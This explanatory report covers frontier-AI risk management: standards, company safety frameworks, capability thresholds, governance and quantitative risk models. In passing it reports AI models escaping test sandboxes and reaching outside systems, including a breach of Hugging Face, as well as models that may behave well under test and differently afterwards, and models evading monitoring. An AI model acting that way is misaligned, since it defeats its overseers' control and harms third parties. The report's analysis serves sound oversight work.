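# Oversight and risk management frameworks for frontier AI and superintelligence

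## What do oversight and risk management mean for frontier AI and superintelligence?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, developers, outside testers and a growing number of governments have been working out procedures to identify and limit the severe harms these models could cause. They have taken much of their approach from older industries where failures kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. It is still unclear how well this approach works for today's models, and it is harder to know how well it would work for systems more capable than their overseers.

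### The basic terms

A frontier AI model is among the most capable at a given time, and it loses that status when better models appear. Frontier models are also general purpose, which causes more of the difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review by researchers at Oxford, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, defines frontier systems as those that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task. Narrow AI does one job, such as reading X-rays or scoring loan applications.

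Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify because it excels at only one task.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal meaning of AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out that meaning, which under the US Code covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A federal document about "SI" may therefore concern a spam filter or a frontier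 model, and the label is not evidence that anyone has built a superintelligence in the older sense.

The order also gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition that reflects what the newest systems can do. No definition appears to have become public by early December, but the adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order requires delivery to the president, not publication. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, will make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details, and a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking.

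Oversight is the ability of people or institutions to see what a model and its developer are doing, to judge it, and to correct or stop it. All three abilities are needed. An engineer may read every command that an AI agent runs and still not recognise the one that opens a back door. A regulator may understand that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop its release. Judgement is the ability most in doubt with a superintelligence, since the overseer would have to assess work that no human could have produced.

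Risk management means reducing the likelihood and severity of harm to a level that someone has agreed to accept. Standards bodies define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes unexpected profits as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues rightly give priority to the safety definition, since a company could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still leave the public exposed to harm.

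People dispute how close existing models are to superintelligence, but by late 2026 the models could do enough to make control a practical question. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a human. On its original chart, that length doubled about every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The gains are uneven. When METR's staff asked models to design new tests, they found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude,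 was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the work. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the usual charts mislead, because in OpenAI's data on its own internal use, the length of real tasks that models finished 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He may be right about the pace. But a model can be dangerous well short of superintelligence, and on 3 December the White House offered reassurance that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed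 no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

If a criminal gang breaks into a hospital's network using a model that is very good at finding software flaws, that is misuse, because the model works as its makers intended but people use it to do harm. If the hospital's own technicians use the model to look for weak points and it crashes the patient records, that is an accident. Loss of control means that the model acts in ways its operators don't want and they cannot readily correct or stop it, for instance because it has copied itself to machines they cannot reach.

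Some incidents can look like either an accident or the early stage of a loss of control. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that OpenAI's models escaped isolated environments during cybersecurity tests in 2026 and got into outside systems, and that Anthropic then disclosed several cases in which Claude had reached real third-party systems during testing. These look like accidents because neither company wanted them to happen, but a model would also cross its boundaries without permission in the early stage of a loss of control. Which term fits depends a good deal on how soon staff noticed and whether they could stop the model.

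Distinguishing these kinds of harm matters because safeguards against one may do nothing against another. Vetting customers helps prevent misuse, but it does not help when a model misbehaves inside the company before anyone outside has access. To prevent accidents, engineers can test the model and limit its permissions, assuming that it is not trying to get around these measures. They cannot assume this when the risk is loss of control. A model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a bridge or an aircraft engine.

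### The risk management cycle

The standards differ in detail, but they all have developers plan, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, monitoring throughout. Suppose a developer is about to finish a model that writes software well and may therefore help people attack computers.

Before any testing, the team decides what the exercise covers and how much risk it will accept. Deciding the scope means choosing whether to assess the model alone or also the tools it can call, and whether to count use inside the company. It helps to set the acceptable level of risk early because a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that the risk it measured is tolerable.

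The team then identifies how harm could occur. It might list a gang using the model to write ransomware, a customer's automated security scan bringing down a power company's network, and an agent breaking out of a test. The team records each scenario in a risk register, along with existing controls and the assumptions behind the entry, so that later readers can see what the team considered and missed.

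Risk analysis means estimating the size of each identified risk. Testers might give the model a series of hacking exercises, and also compare how far people get with the model and with ordinary tools. The difference is the model's uplift. Suppose, hypothetically, that gangs carry out ten serious cyberattacks on hospitals in a normal year and would carry out fifteen with unrestricted access to the model. The model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, is then five extra attacks a year multiplied by the average harm per attack.

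In AI work, "evaluation" usually means a test of a model, but in the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the estimated risk with the level the planners said they would accept. If the planners had settled on no more than two extra attacks a year, an estimate of five is too high, and they must delay the release, restrict it or add safeguards.

Treatment means reducing the estimated number of attacks. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, reserve the strongest cyber abilities for vetted defenders, and guard the model's files against theft. If the new estimate is eleven attacks a year, the residual risk is one extra attack a year, and the release can go ahead. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" at this stage, because "treatment" in ISO 31000 also covers transferring or accepting a risk. For example, insurance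 might pay the damages a developer owes, but it would not prevent an attack from closing a hospital.

Monitoring detects risks that the estimate missed. Users find ways around the model's refusals, or someone connects the model to a tool that the testers never tried. The team then has to return to the earlier steps with what it has learned.

### Why standards for narrow AI fit badly

That example is weak because it relies on a figure of fifteen attacks, and in practice nobody knows that number. The main international standards for AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, were both published in 2023 and mostly address narrow systems. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of the risk management cycle to find where the standards don't fit frontier AI.

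A frontier model's abilities are hard to know in advance because they depend on how people prompt it and on the tools and other software around it. A model that seems harmless in a chat window may be good at breaking into computer systems once it has a browser and a command line. Developers also keep updating models after release. Standards tend to treat setting scope and objectives as an early task, while also recommending constant revision, but it isn't clear when anyone knows enough about a model that keeps changing to set the objectives.

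A safety assessment normally starts from the intended use. The maker of an insulin pump can state this in a sentence, but a frontier model is intended for nearly anything a person might do at a keyboard. Assessors are also supposed to consider foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating it are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Responsibility is also hard to assign. The standards divide duties among producers, providers and users, but a frontier developer is often both producer and provider, and a customer who retrains the model for a new purpose is no longer just a user. No standard method exists for listing who depends on whom in such a chain.

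Frontier AI also lacks an accident record. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work towards such figures because they have long experience of how valves and turbines fail. Frontier AI has existed for only a few years, the technology has changed greatly in that time, and its worst imagined harms have never happened. Developers therefore mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, as a substitute for estimating harm directly.

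Many developers also measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline. This has a precedent in European transport regulation, where one principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. But AI companies choose different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. In the hospital example, suppose five developers release models one after another, each model adds one attack a year, and each developer compares the result with the world as the last release left it. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of one attack a year, even though attacks have risen from ten a year to fifteen, the level that the first team rejected. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect, which is due more to the AI companies' new practice than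 to the old standards.

Their review sorts each open problem by cause: missing scientific consensus, a clash with established risk management, or a failure to carry out what people already agree on. Of the ten problems listed under planning, it attributes five to clashes, five to failures of implementation, and none to missing scientific consensus. Setting acceptable levels of harm or agreeing on a shared baseline is hard and contentious, but on this reading it does not have to wait for a breakthrough in understanding neural networks. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they deliberately offer no solutions. They also caution that a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers have explored it less.

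### From company policies to law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company documents. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy", which tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and promoted it to other developers. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

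A few days after Google DeepMind's publication, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explaining how the company would stay below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold. This was a strong promise as written, but the commitments were not legally binding, and each company would set its own threshold and judge for itself whether it had crossed it.

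In 2025, legislators began to make parts of this practice mandatory. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August, and in September California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is again voluntary, although Business Standard notes that its text leaves room for turning the measures into law later.

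## How does a developer's safety framework turn a test result into a decision?

Safety frameworks consist mostly of if-then rules. If a model proves to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must put matching safeguards in place before going further. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of them. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Anthropic, one of the eight, has since rewritten its conditions.

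### The if-then rule, step by step

A developer first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, and which abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each of the main foreseeable paths to harm. For an attack on a power grid, that set might be the ability to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and to write code that exploits it. Most frameworks cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover a model that could copy itself to other machines or deceive its developer.

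The developer then sets a threshold, usually in words rather than as a test score. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could give a novice real help in making a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or run the whole engineering process on lab equipment without a human.

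OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what people could do using the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed. A developer can't justify releasing a model by showing that it adds little to last year's.

Nobody can ethically check whether a novice would succeed in building a weapon, so testers use substitutes. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, it first runs evaluations with cutoff scores set in advance. A low score helps to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company can then bring in expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and more expensive outside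 tests. Someone has to judge all of this evidence, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule that out.

Low scores can mislead too, if testers don't draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better prompts and tools. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

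Next the developer chooses safeguards that fit the ability. To keep its models from helping people make weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, which scan requests and answers for dangerous content. It also exempts some vetted users from these scans, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights (the files that determine how it operates) from theft. These measures would do little to stop a model from sabotaging its own developer. For that risk, Anthropic recommends limiting what models can access inside the company, reviewing the code they write, monitoring them, and gathering evidence that they have no tendency to deceive.

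In the last step, the developer may have to make separate decisions about training, internal use and release. A model at OpenAI's High level needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do so from inside the laboratory.

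OpenAI has since added more checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During research, the company assumes it can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

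### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August but does not appear to have published a replacement as of early December 2026. The Google DeepMind column follows version 3.0 of the company's framework, the edition that METR compared with the others, except where the column gives another date.

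| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research, above all in AI | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
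| Levels | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | High and Critical for each risk | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk |
| What a level triggers | Company plans, plus stronger measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security for model weights and safeguards on deployment, with conditions for halting |
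| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust must also approve in some cases | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | A company governance body reviews the safety case before release |
| If a rival moves first | May proceed; promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | May adjust its requirements if the rival lacks comparable safeguards and overall risk does not rise | In its February 2025 edition, the company warned that it might adopt some measures only if others did |

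None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specific to cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks in the company's 2025 policy. Anthropic still restricts models with strong cyber abilities, so a framework does not fully show what its developer will hold back. The company released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November only to organisations that had passed its vetting, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

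Anthropic has also largely stopped setting lists of required safeguards in advance. Earlier versions of its policy defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each with its own required controls. The company now uses the term only for protections already in place. For more capable models, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Lists go out of date, and a company can follow one fully and still miss a new danger. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company has followed a list than whether its argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide.

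Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which left room for releasing a high-risk model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. The Decoder noted OpenAI's condition that any such adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. This condition is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could argue that a second unprotected model changes little once a rival's is available. Risk could then rise through a series of steps that each seem small.

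OpenAI wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines severe harm partly in numbers, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and sorts most risks into three tiers. It applies to released models, but only in some cases to models in internal use. The promise to put safeguards on a Critical model during training therefore seems to rest mainly on the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

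OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. At the highest tier, a model surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring its actions and written reasoning cannot reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI would then have to decide whether a model had crossed this threshold when its own monitoring was no longer good evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

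OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026, to a model called GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, the company disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra would reach that level for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

By 18 August OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had further cause for alarm because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It announced stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing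 overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. The framework then required OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, both during development and before release.

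The release began two days later. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios had reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

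Under the framework's highest threshold, Critical, OpenAI changed how it trained Astra and what most customers received, but still released the model. The framework was meant to work this way, since OpenAI had never promised to withhold a Critical model if it could reduce the risks enough. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether it did, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, assessed the safeguards and was revising the rules at the time. OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back, as it later did with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

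Timing was a weakness because safeguards for a Critical model should be in place during development, but testers can only find an ability once the model has it. OpenAI spent August strengthening controls around a model that might already have needed them. It acted on suspicion, which helps, but a developer that wanted to be sure of having the safeguards in time would have to build them before training a model that might reach the Critical level.

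Astra may also have reached the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework, which describes nearly the same abilities as the Critical level. The European code, as METR quotes it, requires each developer to define at least one tier that its model has not reached, so OpenAI needs to add a fourth tier if Astra is already in the top one.

### Anthropic's weapons and AI research thresholds

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. Anthropic plans to respond to such a model with the classifiers, access controls and security measures it calls ASL-3.

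The CB-2 threshold covers new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it could let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Anthropic would then extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and send governments advice on early detection. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including adopting security at about level 4 of the five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation.

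In June 2026 Anthropic published the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had revised the threshold's definition to "better track the threat model of concern".

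The revision may well be an improvement, because "uplift" is vague and testers can at least try to measure whether a model replaces a specialist. But the 2025 policy set its upper weapons threshold at a model that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, and the June finding seems uncomfortably close to that. Readers of the two documents can't easily tell how much of the reassuring result comes from the model and how much from the new definition.

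Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways, and only the first depends on what a particular model can do. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

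Doubling the rate of progress here means making as much progress in one year as a developer would normally make in two. Suppose a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a developer that doubled its rate would make that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the effort does not always produce twice the progress.

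In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much of the research the tools did. The company wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress does not amount to that.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but warned that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. In August it estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that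 view.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because Anthropic based the filing on what it expected from future models and from its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

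Acting on a forecast is sensible here. By the time a benchmark records faster progress, the research behind it is months old, and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only after the event. But outsiders can't see the forecast. The filing does not identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Outsiders therefore have some evidence for the acceleration so far, but little for the forecast acceleration that was decisive.

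Crossing this threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and systematically test how its models tend to behave. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one planned item, an automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers, on 6 October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

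Some of Anthropic's firmer promises apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI research threshold. For example, the company must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. Anthropic says that the company itself has met the threshold, but it does not think Mythos 5.2 has, so it isn't clear whether any existing model counts.

### Who makes the decision

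Banks and other regulated businesses often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and run the product. Each serious risk should have an owner among them, a named person who is accountable for it and can delay work or spend money to reduce it. The second line is a separate risk team that sets the rules and challenges the first line's estimates. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing what they claim. Auditors report to the board, usually through a committee, so that the executives they examine can't suppress the findings.

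Suppose the head of a model team is responsible for managing the risk of cyber misuse and wants to release a model. The risk management team might object that the tests were too easy. If the chief executive overrules the objection, the board committee should hear about the disagreement, and the auditors should later check whether the model team delivered the safeguards it promised.

Frontier developers have parts of this structure. At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and write the risk report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that would elect most of the directors under the structure proposed for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The board and the trust must explicitly approve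 the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk compared with other companies' models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about breaches of it. This is an awkward combination, and a bank would give some of these jobs to separate people. To offset the problem, Anthropic lets staff complain to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it judged the risks well.

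OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closest to a second line. It approves the threat models behind the thresholds and advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. However, OpenAI wrote in its November account only that the group "may" review the company's determinations, without saying how often it does. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides higher-level oversight, and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the same risks for EU purposes.

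The staff behind this structure may also have changed. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the work to other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, OpenAI broke up its specialist risk team in the same month it was deciding whether Astra was Critical. Spreading the work among product teams could make more people take it seriously, but it also makes it more likely that a model's risks will be assessed by people who want to release it.

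The third line, internal audit, is the least developed. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an internal audit team that examines risk decisions and reports directly to the board.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The pledge lasted until February 2026 and did not depend on what anyone else did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces it to the first version of the policy, under which the company would pause if it could not protect the next level of model in time.

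The 24 February version made this commitment conditional. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic will then match their standard. In other situations, it remains free to pause but has not promised to.

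Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models or to influence policy. A company also has reason not to make promises it expects to break. If it believed a long pause would only hand the lead to a worse rival, it would be under great pressure to find that its model had not quite crossed the threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead. It has also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which gives critics more information than the pledge alone did.

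According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed several reasons to doubt that Anthropic still puts safety first, including that it gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including support for California's safety law, aggressive filtering of biological content and a delay to Mythos. These decisions count in the company's favour, but outsiders can't tell from them what it will do next time, which is what a pledge is for.

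The conditions are also very hard to meet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, leading US developers are often only a few months apart. With gaps that small, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. A single reckless competitor would also rule out the second situation, so neither promise would usually apply in the race that the policy was written for. Anthropic says that when it made the change, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

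The loss matters beyond one company because other companies copied the original policy and GovAI considers it one of the foundations of safety laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Late in 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. No pledge required this, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Defenders of the new policy can fairly say that the company still slows down when it thinks it should. But Amodei called the six weeks substantial by the industry's standards, and Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for rivals to do the same. The argument about careless competitors is persuasive against an open-ended unilateral halt, but much less so against a promise to stop for a month or two when safeguards are not ready, so Anthropic could have kept that much of the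 old pledge.

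## How can the size of a risk be estimated?

A risk threshold limits how much harm people might suffer, whereas a capability threshold only determines when a developer may have to add safeguards. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that someone has agreed to tolerate, such as a 1% chance per year of an AI-enabled cyberattack that costs more than $500 million. A definition of severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion, is not a risk threshold unless it is combined with a probability.

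### Why developers measure capabilities instead

A developer can test what its model can do before anyone outside uses it. How much harm that ability causes depends on how many criminals want to use it, how often they try, how well their targets defend themselves and how much a successful attack costs the victim. The developer controls almost none of this and can't observe much of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is also little data on harm that anyone can trace directly to AI.

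Aircraft engineers have to meet a limit on harm itself, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A single plane would have to fly continuously for 114,155 years to reach a billion hours, so they can't check the limit by flying the plane and waiting. They use probabilistic risk assessment instead. In a fault tree, they start from the disaster and work back to every combination of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from one failure and follow what could happen next. They then estimate a probability for each branch.

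Suppose a plane loses its steering only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in ten billion hours, and the design passes. But if contaminated fluid can disable both pumps at once, the failures aren't independent and the design may not pass.

Nuclear engineers use the same trees, and they ask experts for estimates where they lack data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this practice at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for AI. The precedent is limited because attackers, unlike faulty pumps, look for the weakest part of a network and change their methods when defenders fix it.

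### From a risk limit to something a developer can measure

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt this approach for AI developers. It starts with a risk tolerance, the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Ideally, this would be expressed as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the framework allows a limit on the probability of a described event, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

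Engineers can't measure a 10% chance directly, so the developer next builds a risk model. To do this, the developer lists the steps by which the AI model's abilities could lead to the harm and estimates the probability or size of each. The developer then uses the risk model to choose two kinds of measurable signal. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a test of the AI model's abilities. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of exchanges each month in which users get around them.

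Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of how the two fit together. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must keep security at level 3 of RAND's five-level scale to hold the risk of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Once experts have established that link, staff can monitor the test score (the KRI) and the security level (the KCI) as proxies for the 1% limit. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI and the KCI determines the third. A developer that wants less risk at the same test score needs better security. If it can't achieve the security that the limit requires, it has to pause development.

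This resembles the if-then rules that developers already use, and a capability threshold is one kind of KRI. But the company frameworks lack the calculation connecting the two sides, so readers can see which ability triggers which safeguard but not how much risk the company expects to remain. Campos and colleagues argue that a company settles on some amount anyway when it chooses its safeguards, and that most outsiders can't tell what that amount is. They propose that regulators set the tolerance, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for US aircraft, and that developers publish their own until then.

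A developer could split its risk tolerance across capabilities, accepting more risk from coding ability, for example, and less from biology. But the tolerance covers society's risk from all AI systems, so five developers can't each use all of it, and someone would have to divide it among them.

Developers can do most of the work before training. They can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, to predict which KRI thresholds the model will cross, and prepare the safeguards in advance. Linking the indicators to harm is difficult. Campos and colleagues conceded in early 2025 that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given KCI keeps risk below the tolerance.

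### A risk model with invented numbers

The arithmetic of a risk model is simple. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 criminal groups are willing to attack hospital networks, each makes 0.1 serious attempts a year (one every ten years), and 2% of attempts shut a hospital down. The expected number of shutdowns is:

50 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year

That is one every ten years on average. If each shutdown does $200 million of damage, the expected loss is $20 million a year.

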